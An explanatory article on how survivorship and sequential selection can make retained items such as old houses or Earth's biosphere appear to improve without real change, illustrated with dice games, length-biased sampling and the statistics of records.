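# Selection by survival and sequential selection: when retained items improve without any real change

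## What are selection by survival and sequential selection?

Selection by survival and sequential selection can each make things seem to improve over time only because of what remains to be observed. In selection by survival, many items start out together and the fragile ones disappear, which raises the average among the rest. Sequential selection needs only one system, which passes through a series of states, some brief and some long. Anyone who looks at it will probably find it in one of the long ones. Both terms are used in a debate about why Earth has stayed fit for life for some 3.5 billion years, but the same kind of puzzle arises with ordinary things such as old houses.

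In 2014 the engineer Henry Petroski complained in the *New York Times* of cheap materials and poor workmanship in American construction. The economist Paul Krugman, replying in Truthout's *Were Homes Really Built Better in the Past?*, agreed that almost everyone has the impression that old houses are better made than new ones, but he worried that the surviving houses were a biased sample. Shoddy buildings were much more likely than good ones to collapse or be demolished, he argued, so the old buildings we know are the best of their generation. He remembered the Boston "triple-deckers" he and his friends rented as graduate students, where the floors sloped so badly that some people kept the refrigerator shut with a rope. Krugman did not conclude that Petroski was wrong, but said he would need better evidence.

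So the houses still standing from 1900 could be sounder on average than this year's houses even if the builders of 1900 were no better than today's, or were worse. But a survivorship explanation can be plausible and still be false. *Against the survival of the prettiest* (Works in Progress, 2022) tests a similar explanation, that old buildings look better because the ugly ones were demolished. If that were true, old photographs should show many ugly buildings. The essay finds few, either in aerial pictures, which start with Boston in 1860, or in a collection of 95,000 photographs of early twentieth-century Britain. Nor does it find them in places like nineteenth-century Paris, where so much still stands that demolition can't have removed many. "Ugly" here is one person's judgement, and aerial photographs hide a lot, but this is the right kind of check because it looks at the buildings that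 disappeared. The essay also grants that the old housing of the rural poor was bad and has mostly gone, and that people now live in far better-built homes than their ancestors did. Survivorship may well explain much of the sturdiness of old houses, but rather little of their looks.

### Where the two names come from

The Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis developed in the 1970s, holds that life helps to keep Earth habitable. In a slightly more exact version, *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* (Arthur and Wilkinson, 2026) says that all life and the non-living processes it interacts with form one system, and that the behaviour of the whole system, such as its regulation of temperature, generally benefits life. Earth's continued habitability needs explaining because, as *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018) describes, the planet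 has come through a steadily brightening Sun, shifts in volcanic and tectonic activity, and occasional massive meteorites.

Evolutionary biologists mostly disliked the Gaia idea. Their standard explanation for anything that looks well adapted is natural selection. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for it: individuals in a population must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit the difference. A planet does not meet these conditions because, as Meynell and Lopez (2025) sum up the complaint in *Gaia*, there is no population of Gaias and Gaia has no offspring. Arthur and Wilkinson add that the critics took Gaia for an extreme case of group selection, an already controversial idea in biology, with only one group.

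Many scientists attribute Earth's long habitability to luck, according to The Conversation's *Scientists finally have an explanation for the Gaia puzzle*. If the planet had permanently frozen over or overheated, nobody would be here to ask why it stayed habitable.

W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist who had been one of the early critics, later changed his response and proposed in 2014 that selection can happen without reproduction. If things that neither compete nor reproduce differ in how well they last, the traits that help them last will become more common among those that remain. Lenton and colleagues define selection by survival in nearly these terms. Arthur and Wilkinson trace the idea to work by the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard from 2008 onwards, and it has several other names.

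The second part of Doolittle's proposal, which is easy to confuse with the first, is that a thing that lasts has more time to acquire further traits that help it last. That may be true of a biosphere, but it is a claim about items changing. In the narrow sense, selection by survival means only the first part, the filter, which doesn't require any item to change.

The idea of sequential selection came from climate science. Resilience credits Richard Betts with first suggesting it in the early 2000s, and Betts and Timothy Lenton set it out in 2007 in a short article, "Second Chances for Lucky Gaia". The idea was partly inspired by a letter from the evolutionary theorist W. D. Hamilton, which Lenton and colleagues quote. Hamilton imagined that "repetitions over time alone" might do, much more weakly, what natural selection does with repetitions over both time and space.

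In sequential selection on Earth, life appears and an evolutionary innovation eventually alters the environment. If the change is harmful, but the harm arrives too slowly to check the organisms responsible, the planet drifts towards the edge of habitability. It might freeze almost completely, with life surviving only around a few geothermal sites. This near-fatal episode acts as a reset, and a new arrangement of life and environment develops from what remains. The cycle repeats until an arrangement happens to be stable, and that arrangement lasts until another innovation or an outside shock upsets it. The arrangements never compete with one another. Lenton and colleagues describe the principle with a borrowed phrase, "fragile systems are fleeting", and cite the "homeostat" as an early machine that worked this way. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby built it in the late 1940s from four wartime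 bomb-navigation devices. Whenever one of its main variables left a set range, the machine rewired itself at random until it found a stable wiring.

Such a system tends to look more stable to an observer than it is, because long-lasting states take up more of its time. Suppose half of its states last one year and half last nine. The nine-year states then take up 90 per cent of the time, so a visitor who arrives in a random year has a 90 per cent chance of finding the system in one, even though they make up only half of its states.

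Lenton and colleagues discussed the two ideas together in 2018. In *Selection Principles for Gaia*, Arthur and Nicholson (2019) describe sequential selection as selection by survival with the trials run one after another instead of all at once. They tested both in a computer model of interacting species, with mutation switched off so that no new species could arise. Across 1,000 runs, the average population of the surviving ecosystems rose with time because the sparsely populated ones had gone extinct. When they instead replaced each extinct ecosystem with a new random one, populations late in the run were again high, because weak ecosystems kept dying until a durable one appeared.

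In both experiments the fresh material was no better at the end than at the start. Real resets may differ, because dormant microbes and sheltered species survive a catastrophe. The next ecosystem then assembles from a stock that earlier successes have enlarged, and in the simulations a larger starting stock led to more stable ecosystems. *Does Gaia Play Dice?* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2023), which reduces the subject to dice games, calls this sequential selection with memory: past successes widen or improve what can come up next. Of the mechanisms the paper compares, only this one gives the system itself a tendency to improve.

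### The terms of the problem

Houses and planets raise the same question, and a few definitions make it possible to ask it of both.

The *underlying process* is whatever generates the items, such as the building trade of a given decade or the chemistry and biology that give planets their biospheres. The relevant feature of this process is the probability of each trait, for instance that half of all new houses are sound. The *retention rule* determines which items are kept, such as those that survive, set a record, score best or pass a test. A *retained trait* is a property measured only on the items the rule keeps.

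Let *X* be the soundness of a house. The underlying process determines E[*X*], the average over all houses built. A person walking down an old street sees E[*X* | kept], the average over the houses still there. If sounder houses are more likely to be kept, E[*X* | kept] is higher than E[*X*], and it can keep rising for a century while E[*X*] stays the same.

To find out how much of a trend retention alone can produce, we can model the items as *independent and identical draws*, which rules out any improvement in the process. The draws are independent if none influences another, and identical if they all come from the same unchanged distribution. Real houses break both conditions, since builders copy one another and building codes change, but the model gives a baseline. If the average rises even with independent and identical draws, a rising average is not by itself evidence that the process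 has changed.

A *sampling artefact* is a pattern that comes from which items, or which moments, somebody observes, with no change in any item or in the underlying process. Arthur and Nicholson use the term for the growing fitness of surviving planets. The visitor's 90 per cent chance of arriving in a long state is an artefact too, one of moments instead of items. (Whether survival can still count as explaining a trait, or explains only why we get to see it, is a dispute of its own.)

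### Four ways to get an apparent gain

When retained items look better than they used to, the gain can come from one or more of four sources.

An item's high score may be due to *measurement luck*, the part of a score that is noise and would not recur on a fresh measurement. Suppose ten identical houses each have a true soundness of 70 out of 100, and a surveyor's scores are off by a few points, as often too high as too low. The town gives a plaque to the top scorer, which gets 78. If the surveyor scores that house again, it is as likely to score below 70 as above it, because the extra eight points were measurement error.

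A *composition effect* is a change in an average that comes from items entering or leaving while each item stays the same. Yoshida (2017), in *Economic Depreciation in the Property Value*, has a neat model of one. Each building loses value at its own constant rate, and its owner demolishes it once the value falls to scrap level. Put some illustrative numbers in. Let the rates be spread evenly from 2 to 10 per cent a year, so that the average is 6, and let scrap level be a tenth of the original value. The fastest-wearing buildings go after 23 years. By year 50 only those that wear at less than 4.6 per cent a year are left, about a third of the total, and their average rate is 3.3 per cent. The typical standing building now wears out at close to half the original pace, and no building has changed its rate. (Somebody who worked only from demolition records would make the opposite mistake, because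 short-lived buildings turn up there more often.)

Houses can also improve when their owners renovate them, for example by replacing the roof and wiring. This is *within-item change*, in which the same item's trait changes. It can be hard to distinguish from a composition effect. In sales data from Centre County, Pennsylvania, Yoshida found that houses with a lot of floor space fall to about 60 per cent of their price when new by age forty, after which prices recover somewhat. He suspects that the recovery is due to the scope for renovation or to historic character. But he compared houses of different ages rather than following the same houses through time, and the curve would also turn upwards if the worst of the large old houses were gone.

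Finally, the odds for new items may shift, which is *process change*. Japan revised the earthquake standard in its national building code in 1950, 1971, 1981 and 2000, each time after a major earthquake. If builders followed the code, a house from 1985 came from a different distribution than a house from 1965, and the gain would show in a random sample of brand-new houses, before any had fallen down. The revisions also left many existing buildings out of compliance, and Yoshida counts rapid technical progress of this kind among the reasons Japanese buildings lose value so fast. In his model, a building that loses value faster is torn down sooner, so a single reform can both improve new buildings and speed up the removal of older ones.

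Whether items can appear to improve without any real change depends on which of these counts as real. Hardly anyone would count measurement luck. Whether the composition effect counts depends on what a person wants to know. It is real for a family choosing among the houses on an old street, because the bad houses are gone and the family will not end up in one. It is irrelevant to Petroski's complaint, which was about how Americans build now, and only process change bears on that. Within-item change matters a great deal to the owner of a house but is not evidence about the builders.

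The answer also depends on what one counts as an item. If the item is a planet, it has changed when it settles into a stable state after several disasters. If each state is an item, none of them changed, and the short ones ended. Concrete columns are another example. Old Structures' *Forgotten Practice* (2021), a post on an engineering blog about old buildings, describes the American recommendations of 1913, which allowed three designs: columns with lengthwise steel bars and no ties around them, columns with ties and no lengthwise bars, and columns with both. Research then showed that the first two could fail catastrophically, and engineers stopped using them. If the items are buildings, this is a process change, because new columns became safer. If the items are designs, it is only survival, because the good design already existed in 1913 and the other two disappeared.

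## How can the average rise when nothing has changed?

It is hard to be sure that nothing has changed in a building trade or on a planet, but easy with dice. In each of the dice games that Arthur and Nicholson invented, the number on top of a die is also the time it lasts. A die that lands on 4 stays that way for four time steps, after which the player either takes it away or rolls it again. Roughly, the die represents an inhabited planet, each roll is a period of stability for its biosphere, and the number is how long that biosphere persists. All the games start at step 1, and the quantity of interest is the average number showing at step *t*.

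### Many dice, rolled once

For selection by survival, the player rolls a great many *M*-sided dice together, once each, and removes each die when its time is up. At step 1 every face from 1 to *M* is equally common. The dice showing 1 then leave, after the next step the dice showing 2 leave, and so on. At step *t* the table therefore holds the faces *t*, *t* + 1, …, *M* in equal numbers. There are *M* − *t* + 1 such faces and they add up to (*M* − *t* + 1)(*M* + *t*)/2, so

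average at step *t* = (*M* + *t*)/2.

(The printed derivation divides by *M* − *t* where it should have *M* − *t* + 1, but the result is right.)

With ten-sided dice, the average rises by half a point per step, from 5.5 at step 1 to 10 at step 10, although no die changes value. If the player starts with 1,000 dice, about 100 are left at step 10, and each has shown a 10 since the beginning. The whole rise is a composition effect, caused by removing the lower dice. Arthur and Wilkinson suggest using this simple kind of survival as a null model, a baseline for comparison with any claim that something more is going on.

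The line is straight because a fair die spreads lifetimes evenly. If things instead fail at random, each with its own hazard, the result is a curve.

### One die, rolled for ever

Sequential selection needs only one die. Whenever its time is up, the player rolls it again, and this continues forever. The average at each step is taken over thousands of imagined players doing this separately, all starting at step 1.

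The players' average at step 1 is 5.5, as before. By step 2, one player in ten has finished with a 1 and rolls again, getting 5.5 on average. The other nine still have numbers from 2 to 10, which average 6. The overall average is now 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.95. It keeps rising for a while because players with low numbers soon roll again, while those with high numbers keep them longer.

To find where it ends up, count time steps instead of rolls. Suppose ten rolls happen to produce each face once. They take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 steps, and ten of those steps show a 10 while only one shows a 1. Adding up the numbers on show at all 55 steps gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + … + 10 × 10 = 385, and 385/55 = 7. For a die with *M* faces the same sum is

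[*M*(*M* + 1)(2*M* + 1)/6] ÷ [*M*(*M* + 1)/2] = (2*M* + 1)/3.

Arthur and Nicholson give this long-run value. The averages leading up to it can be calculated from *u*(*t*), the chance that a player rolls at step *t*. Every player rolls at step 1, so *u*(1) = 1, and *u* is zero before that. At later steps, a player rolls if an earlier roll has just run out, so *u*(*t*) = [*u*(*t* − 1) + *u*(*t* − 2) + … + *u*(*t* − *M*)]/*M*. A die shows *k* at step *t* if it landed on *k* at any of the last *k* steps, including step *t*. Multiplying each *k* by the chance that a die shows it, then adding the results, gives the last column of this table, for ten-sided dice.

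| Step | Survival: dice left out of 1,000 | Survival: average | Sequential: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 900 | 6.0 | 5.95 |
| 4 | 700 | 7.0 | 6.68 |
| 6 | 500 | 8.0 | 7.14 |
| 8 | 300 | 9.0 | 7.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.0 | 7.03 |
| 11 | 0 | none | 6.73 |
| 16 | 0 | none | 7.05 |
| Long run | 0 | none | 7.00 |

The sequential average overshoots 7 because all the players started together. At step 8, three in ten still hold an opening roll of 8, 9 or 10, and those rolls then expire at nearly the same time. At step 11, about 24 per cent of players roll again, compared with 18 per cent in the long run, and these new rolls lower the average. The swings shrink as the players' rolls become less synchronised, and from step 13 onwards the average stays within a tenth of 7.

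The average rises measurably over the first eight steps, by almost a third, and then levels off. From then on, someone who looks at a random moment sees 7 on average. This stays above the die's average of 5.5 per roll, which has been the same since the first roll.

### Why a random moment falls in a long state

Statisticians call this *length-biased* or size-biased sampling: the chance of picking an item is proportional to its length. Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013), in *Size bias for one and all*, set out the general formula. Let *X* be the duration of a state picked at random from a list of all the states, and let *X*\* be the duration of the state in progress at a random moment. Then

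E[*X*\*] = E[*X*²]/E[*X*] = E[*X*] + Var(*X*)/E[*X*].

The gap between the average a visitor sees and the average the process produces is the variance divided by the mean. For a ten-sided die, the variance is 8.25 and the mean is 5.5, so the gap is 1.5 and the visitor sees an average of 7. If every state lasted equally long, the variance and the gap would both be zero. The gap has no upper limit, since the ratio of E[*X*\*] to E[*X*] can take any value from 1 to infinity.

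*The Waiting-Time Paradox* (Masuda and Porter, 2020) describes a stop with nine buses an hour, six of which come after a gap of 4 minutes and three after a gap of 12. A passenger who turns up at random waits 4 minutes 24 seconds on average. This is longer than half the average gap, which is 3 minutes 20 seconds, because the long gaps fill 36 minutes of the hour and the passenger is more likely to arrive during one of them.

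The bias can also arise without any passage of time. Arratia and colleagues describe an old method for measuring textile fibres that the statistician David Cox criticised in 1969. A worker gripped a bundle with a pincer, removed the loose fibres and measured the rest, but the pincer was more likely to miss short fibres. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents an AI system's knowledge as points on a line, with users' tasks falling anywhere between them. More tasks fall in wide gaps than in narrow ones, so the gaps users encounter are wider on average than a plain list of the gaps would suggest.

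### Adding memory

Arthur and Nicholson's last two games are sequential selection with memory. The waiting rule is the same as before, with one line added.

In the first of them the player starts with one *M*-sided die and adds another die each time the number on show is *M*. With several dice, the player rolls them all and only the highest counts. The highest of *r* dice averages about *M* × *r*/(*r* + 1) + ½. For ten-sided dice the exact figures are 5.5 with one die, 7.15 with two and just under 8 with three. While the dice are still few compared with *M*, the chance that a roll shows an *M* is about *r*/*M*, so the player needs about *M*/*r* rolls to earn the next die. Multiplying the number of rolls by the time each one lasts gives about *M*²/(*r* + 1) steps with exactly *r* dice. Each stage is shorter than the one before, and the number of dice grows exponentially:

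*r*(*t*) ≈ 1.5 × e^(*t*/*M*²), with average number on show ≈ *M* × *r*(*t*)/(1 + *r*(*t*)).

The average follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at *M*. The exponential growth in the number of dice assumes a large *M*. With a few dozen ten-sided dice on the table, nearly every roll includes a 10, so a new die arrives about every ten steps and the number of dice grows only linearly. By then the average is so close to *M* that the slower growth hardly affects it.

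The other memory game has one die and no ceiling. The die starts with a single face, and each time it lands on its highest face the player adds one more. With *M* faces this takes *M* rolls on average, lasting (*M* + 1)/2 steps each, so the stage lasts *M*(*M* + 1)/2 steps. The stages last 1, 3, 6, 10, … steps and their total up to *M* is roughly *M*³/6. Turning that round,

*M* ≈ ∛(6*t*), with average number on show ≈ (2∛(6*t*) + 1)/3.

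The growth never stops but it is very slow. The die gets its tenth face after 165 steps on average and its hundredth after 166,650. Better states last longer, and so each success postpones the next attempt. (This formula averages over time steps, whereas the formula for extra dice averages over rolls. The shapes of the two curves are comparable, their exact levels are not.)

The improvement in these two games is real because of one added rule, "add a die" in one and "add a face" in the other. Without it, the game with extra dice becomes plain sequential selection, and the game with extra faces shows a 1 for ever. The added rule affects which numbers come up, while the waiting rule affects only how long each number stays in view. If each number is counted once, however long it stays, the average is 5.5 at any stage of plain sequential selection, almost 8 with three ten-sided dice, and 10.5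 with a twenty-sided die.

The ecosystem simulations that Arthur and Nicholson ran before the dice games behave similarly. With mutation switched on, new species kept arising and now and then upset the established ones, and the next community assembled from whatever species were around. Averaged over 1,000 runs, population and diversity rose with the logarithm of time, and upheavals became rarer. Most of the runs lasted to the end, so the loss of weak runs probably doesn't explain the rise. But the measure of how much the species helped their environment stayed positive without visibly growing.

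### A slow rise is not proof of memory

For dice, a trend that stops means plain sequential selection and a trend that continues means memory, because no state of a ten-sided die can last more than ten steps. This rule fails when durations have no such limit and very long ones are common enough.

*Statistics of the occupation time of renewal processes*, by Godrèche and Luck, analyses what is essentially sequential selection, a process in which one state follows another and the durations are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose the chance that a state lasts longer than *x* falls off like 1/*x*^θ. If θ is between 1 and 2, the average duration is finite but the variance is not, so the formula for the gap gives infinity. The average length of the state in progress at time *t* then grows in proportion to *t*^(2 − θ). If θ is below 1, even the average duration is infinite, and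 the current state has on average been going on for a fixed share, 1 − θ, of the time since the start. For θ = ½, that share is half, whenever one looks.

When θ = 5/3, the average duration of the current state grows as the cube root of time. The curve for the die with extra faces also follows a cube root, although only one of the two processes improves.

Only the fresh draws distinguish the heavy-tailed process from the dice game. In the heavy-tailed process, each new state comes from the same distribution as the first, while in the dice game it comes from a better one. But fresh draws can also mislead an observer who has to wait for a state to end before knowing how long it lasted. At time *t*, no finished state can have lasted longer than *t*, so the average over finished states starts too low and gradually rises towards the true mean, even though the process hasn't changed. Dice players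 don't have this problem because a die shows its number as soon as it lands, whereas a biosphere doesn't show at the start of a state how long that state will last.

### Has the process changed, or only its state?

One might object that the memory games have not changed either, since "add a face when the highest one comes up" is as fixed a rule as "roll again". If a fixed rule means an unchanging process, then nothing changed in any of these games.

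Mathematicians have long studied such processes, mostly as urn models. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, starts with the simplest, Pólya's urn, which holds one red ball and one black. A ball is drawn at random and put back with another of the same colour, and this is repeated indefinitely. Each draw changes the odds of the next, although the rule stays the same. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Other urns gain new possibilities, like the die with extra faces. In *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023), a novelty adds several balls of new colours to the urn.

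Pólya's urn supports the objection. The probability of any sequence of draws depends only on how many reds and blacks it contains, not on their order. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti then implies that the draws look exactly like draws from an urn whose odds were picked at random beforehand and never changed, so no list of colours, however long, could show whether the odds had moved.

This does not apply to the die with extra faces, because there the order of the rolls matters. The first roll can't be a 2, but later rolls can. No die with fixed odds, even a loaded one, gives low numbers early and high numbers late in game after game. The odds have therefore changed during the game, and how to classify that change depends on what counts as an item. If each roll is an item, the underlying process is the set of probabilities for the next roll, which has shifted, so this is process change. If a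 whole game is an item, the underlying process is the rulebook, which has stayed the same. Every new game starts again with one face, so the gain is within-item change. Either way, the rise is not a sampling artefact, because a fresh roll at step 1,000 is higher on average than a roll at step 1.

The objection is partly right, because the gain is in the state of the game and not in its rules. Removing the extra faces would remove the gain.

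The memory involved can also be very slight. Arthur and Nicholson picture a particle bouncing through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the one to its left. The particle leaves small boxes quickly and large ones much more slowly, so it tends to drift to the right with no force pushing it. If the boxes were in random order, it would still spend most of its time in large ones, but it would not drift. The boxes and the laws of motion never change. The only memory is the particle's current position, which is enough because neighboring boxes are similar in size.

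In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) defines a system as subject to cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and the current state lasts about as long as recent ones did. Selection by survival doesn't meet this definition because it produces no new variation, just as a stack of ever finer sieves sorts gravel without making any. Plain sequential selection doesn't meet it either, because each state is independent of the one before.

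Arthur uses a lock with 23 letter wheels to show how much memory helps. A person who spins all the wheels every second needs about 10²⁵ years to hit a given phrase, while one who leaves each wheel alone once it is right needs about ten minutes. Adding people helps far less. A billion random tries are enough for a phrase of about six letters, and a billion people making a billion tries each get to about twelve. These figures show how much memory can speed up a search, but they are not estimates for planets, because a biosphere, unlike a lock, has no right answer.

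### What the dice leave out

None of the sequential games can end, but Arthur and Nicholson mention a possible rule that would eliminate any player who rolls a 1. With a ten-sided die, more than half the players would be gone after seven rolls, and the average among those still playing would reflect both selection by survival and sequential selection. They left the rule out to keep the two apart. *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger* (2024), which they later wrote with N. J. Mayne, simulates a biosphere that outside shocks can wipe out. Two periods of weak shocks can have a larger effect on population than one. With strong shocks, the second period adds little, because the first has already either pushed the system into a better state or destroyed it. The averages cover only the runs that survived, so part of any gain may again come from a change in which runs are counted.

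The trend in selection by survival also depends on all the dice starting at once. Suppose the player rolls a new batch of ten-sided dice at every step and still removes each die when its time is up. After ten steps, the 10s from all ten batches are still on the table, but only the newest batch still has its 1s, so each face is present in proportion to its number. The average is then 385/55 = 7, the same as for a single die rolled for ever. A constantly renewed stock therefore has a higher average than its new arrivals, but that average does not keep rising.

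In the memory games, extra dice and extra faces are permanent, whereas species that survive a catastrophe in some refuge may die out later. In Arthur's lock, correct wheels can also slip. Above a certain rate of slipping, gains disappear as fast as they come, and the search is no better than guessing.

Finally, a die's number *is* its lifetime. Usually the trait of interest is something else and is only correlated with lasting. If a state lasts for a time *X* and has a trait *Y*, the average of *Y* at a random moment is

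E[*XY*]/E[*X*] = E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*)/E[*X*],

so only the part of *Y* that goes together with duration gets a lift. Arratia and colleagues give an example from medicine. Screening is more likely to catch a disease that spends a long time in its early, detectable stage. Such cases tend to be slow ones, and the patients would have lived longer anyway, so a study that makes no allowance for this overestimates what early treatment does for survival. The covariance can also be negative. If buildings with large windows were prettier but came down sooner, the buildings standing at any given moment would be plainer on average than the ones people had built.

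## How fast do the best result and the record improve by chance?

In the dice games, items stayed in view because they lasted. A record book is stricter because it keeps only the best result so far. A new attempt replaces that result only if it beats it, so the record can only stay the same or improve, even when every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. How fast it improves depends on the number of attempts and the shape of that distribution.

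### The largest of *n* draws

Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a single draw is no greater than *x*. The largest of *n* draws is no greater than *x* only if all *n* of them are, and for independent draws those chances multiply:

P(largest of *n* draws ≤ *x*) = *F*(*x*)^*n*.

Suppose one attempt in a hundred reaches a very good score. The chance that a single attempt fails to reach it is 0.99, and the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. A hundred attempts therefore give a 63 per cent chance of at least one very good score, and a thousand make it almost certain.

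Statisticians call the value at a given rank in a sample an *order statistic*, so the largest draw is the top order statistic. Its average is easiest to find when each draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The *n* draws cut that interval into *n* + 1 gaps, each 1/(*n* + 1) long on average. The largest draw is one gap below 1, so it averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The same fraction appeared in the average for the highest of several dice.

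The table gives the average largest value for this distribution and three others. The normal column is in standard deviations above the mean. The exponential distribution has a mean of 1, and a draw exceeds *x* with probability e^(−*x*). In the power-law column, a draw exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1.

| Draws | Even, 0 to 1 | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
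| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 5.7 |
| 27 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 3.89 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 56.1 |

With evenly spread draws, the best result soon gets close to the maximum possible value. Normal draws have no maximum, but each further tenfold increase in attempts adds less to the best result. The first ten attempts give a best result of 1.54, the next ninety add 0.97, and the next nine hundred add 0.73. With exponential draws, each further tenfold increase adds about 2.3. With the power law, a hundred times as many attempts give a best result ten times as large.

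Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, derives the general rates for large *n*. The largest normal draw grows like √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations and the largest exponential draw like ln *n*. If the chance of exceeding *x* falls off like 1/*x*^α, the largest draw grows like *n*^(1/α). The normal rate is rough at ordinary sample sizes. For 1,000 draws it gives 3.7, but the correct figure is 3.24. If many people each take the best of *n* normal draws, their results lie closer together as *n* grows. For exponential draws the scatter stays about the same. For power laws it grows in proportion to the best result, so a few enormous jumps account for most of the progress.

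The surveyor's top score of 78, among ten houses that each have a true soundness of 70, is about what would be expected from the table if the errors are normal with a standard deviation of five points. Among a thousand such houses, the top score would be about 86.

### How often a record falls

When the draws arrive one at a time, a record is a draw that exceeds all earlier ones. The first draw counts as a record by convention. The largest of the first ten draws is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions, because the draws are interchangeable. The tenth draw is therefore a record with probability 1/10. In general, draw *n* is a record with probability 1/*n*. This holds for any continuous distribution, since continuity rules out ties.

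*Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) shows by direct calculation why the probability that the newest draw is a record doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. If the newest draw has the value *x*, all *n* − 1 earlier draws are smaller with probability *F*(*x*)^(*n* − 1). Averaging over *x*, with *u* = *F*(*x*), gives the integral of *u*^(*n* − 1) from 0 to 1, which is 1/*n* for every continuous distribution.

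The expected number of records in *n* draws is the sum of these chances:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.577.

The expected number of records is 2.9 in 10 draws, 5.2 in 100, 7.5 in 1,000 and only 14.4 in a million. Glick, in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, reports that even mathematicians and statisticians guess far too high for the longer series. Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Records in Sequences of Random Variables* applies the same calculation to a city's highest temperature of each year. In an unchanging climate, people would on average have lived through two record years by the age of 4, three by 11, four by 31 and five by 83.

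K. N. Chandler published the first study of such records in 1952, and Alfréd Rényi independently laid the theoretical foundations, according to the short history in Godrèche and Luck (2021), in *Record statistics of integrated random walks and the random acceleration process*. Rényi proved that the number of records divided by ln *n* tends to 1 as a series gets longer. The scatter around the expected number is considerable in short series. Among 100 draws its standard deviation is 1.9, but ten or more records still turn up less than 5 per cent of the time. (An excess of records can therefore serve as a test for a trend.)

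Glick compared the theory with 65 years of rainfall in Vancouver, treating each calendar month as a separate series. He counted record highs and record lows in each series, reading it forwards and then backwards, which made 48 counts. They averaged 4.77, and the theory predicts 4.76. The match is this close partly by luck, since the four counts for each month come from the same 65 numbers. The counts for hours of sunshine were also near the prediction, but athletics results did not fit the theory.

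Because the number of records grows slowly, a laboratory can expect to find the weakest of 100 boards by breaking only about five of them. It loads the first board until it breaks, then loads each of the others only up to the lowest breaking point so far. After the first, a board breaks only if it sets a new record low.

### Long waits and a chart that never falls

When draws are independent and identically distributed, a record at one draw does not affect the chance of a record at the next, but that chance shrinks as the series gets longer. After *n* draws, the next *m* draws contain no record with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is the chance that the best of all *n* + *m* draws was among the first *n*. After 100 attempts, a person has an even chance of beating their best within the next 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within the next 1,900.

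After *n* draws, the expected wait for the next record is infinite, although a new record is certain to come eventually. The expected wait is the sum, over all *m* from zero upwards, of the chance that the current record still stands after *m* more draws. That chance is *n*/(*n* + *m*), which shrinks too slowly for the sum to converge. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Waiting for the Next Record* gives 29,363 as the number of further draws needed after the fifth record for a 95 per cent chance of a sixth. Krug notes in *Records in a changing world* that if the latest record came at draw 1,000, the previous one came at around draw 500 on average, whereas the expected date of the next one is infinite.

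How much a new record improves on the old one depends on the distribution. With evenly spread draws, the new record is equally likely to fall anywhere between the old one and the ceiling, so on average it halves the remaining distance. The *k*th record then averages 1 − (1/2)^*k*. *On the Distribution and Moments of Record Values in Increasing Populations* (Charalambides, 2007) also gives this result. Exponential draws are memoryless, so a new record exceeds the old one by 1 on average, however high the old one is. The average best result therefore equals the expected number of records, which is why the exponential column of the table contains the same 2.93, 5.19 and 7.49. In the power-law case, each new record is on average twice the old one.

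Records can therefore improve in shrinking, equal or growing steps while the underlying process stays the same. A fixed distribution with a heavy enough tail produces growing steps, so growing steps alone are not enough to show that progress is accelerating.

A chart of the standing record never falls, because a poor result cannot lower the best earlier one. The line would go flat if performances got worse, but it is also flat most of the time when nothing changes. After *n* draws from an unchanged distribution, the standing record is equally likely to date from any of them, so on average it has stood for about half the length of the series. A long flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that people have reached a limit, and an upward step is weak evidence that anyone has improved.

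### When the number of attempts grows

So far we have assumed one attempt per period. In practice the number of attempts often grows, and then the slowdown in new records can disappear.

Let *N*₁ be the number of draws in the first period, *N*₂ the number in the second, and so on. Every draw made so far is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the newest period, number *k*, holds the all-time record is its share of all the draws:

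*N*ₖ/(*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ₖ).

Suppose the number of attempts doubles each period, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, while the distribution of results stays the same. The newest period's share of all attempts so far, which is also its chance of holding the record, is then 1, 2/3, 4/7 and 8/15, and it approaches one half. So about every second period brings a new all-time best for as long as the doubling continues. If attempts grow by a factor of *g* each period, the share tends to 1 − 1/*g*, so with tenfold growth the newest period holds the record about nine times out of ten.

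Yang published this model in 1975, prompted by the frequency of new records at the Olympic Games. As Charalambides states it, the result at each Games is the highest of a set of independent draws from the same distribution, one for each person in the world. Yang showed that the wait between records tends towards a geometric distribution, like the wait for heads when tossing a coin once per period that lands heads with probability 1 − 1/*g*. The average wait is then *g*/(*g* − 1) periods, whereas it is infinite if the number of attempts per period stays constant. Gaver and Jacobs (1978), in *Non-homogeneously paced random records and associated extremal processes*, found that records also eventually arrive at a steady average rate when attempts occur at random moments and their rate grows exponentially.

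With slower growth, the newest period's chance of holding the record still falls toward zero. If the numbers of attempts are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the newest of *k* periods holds the record with probability 2/(*k* + 1), which for large *k* is nearly twice the chance with constant attempts.

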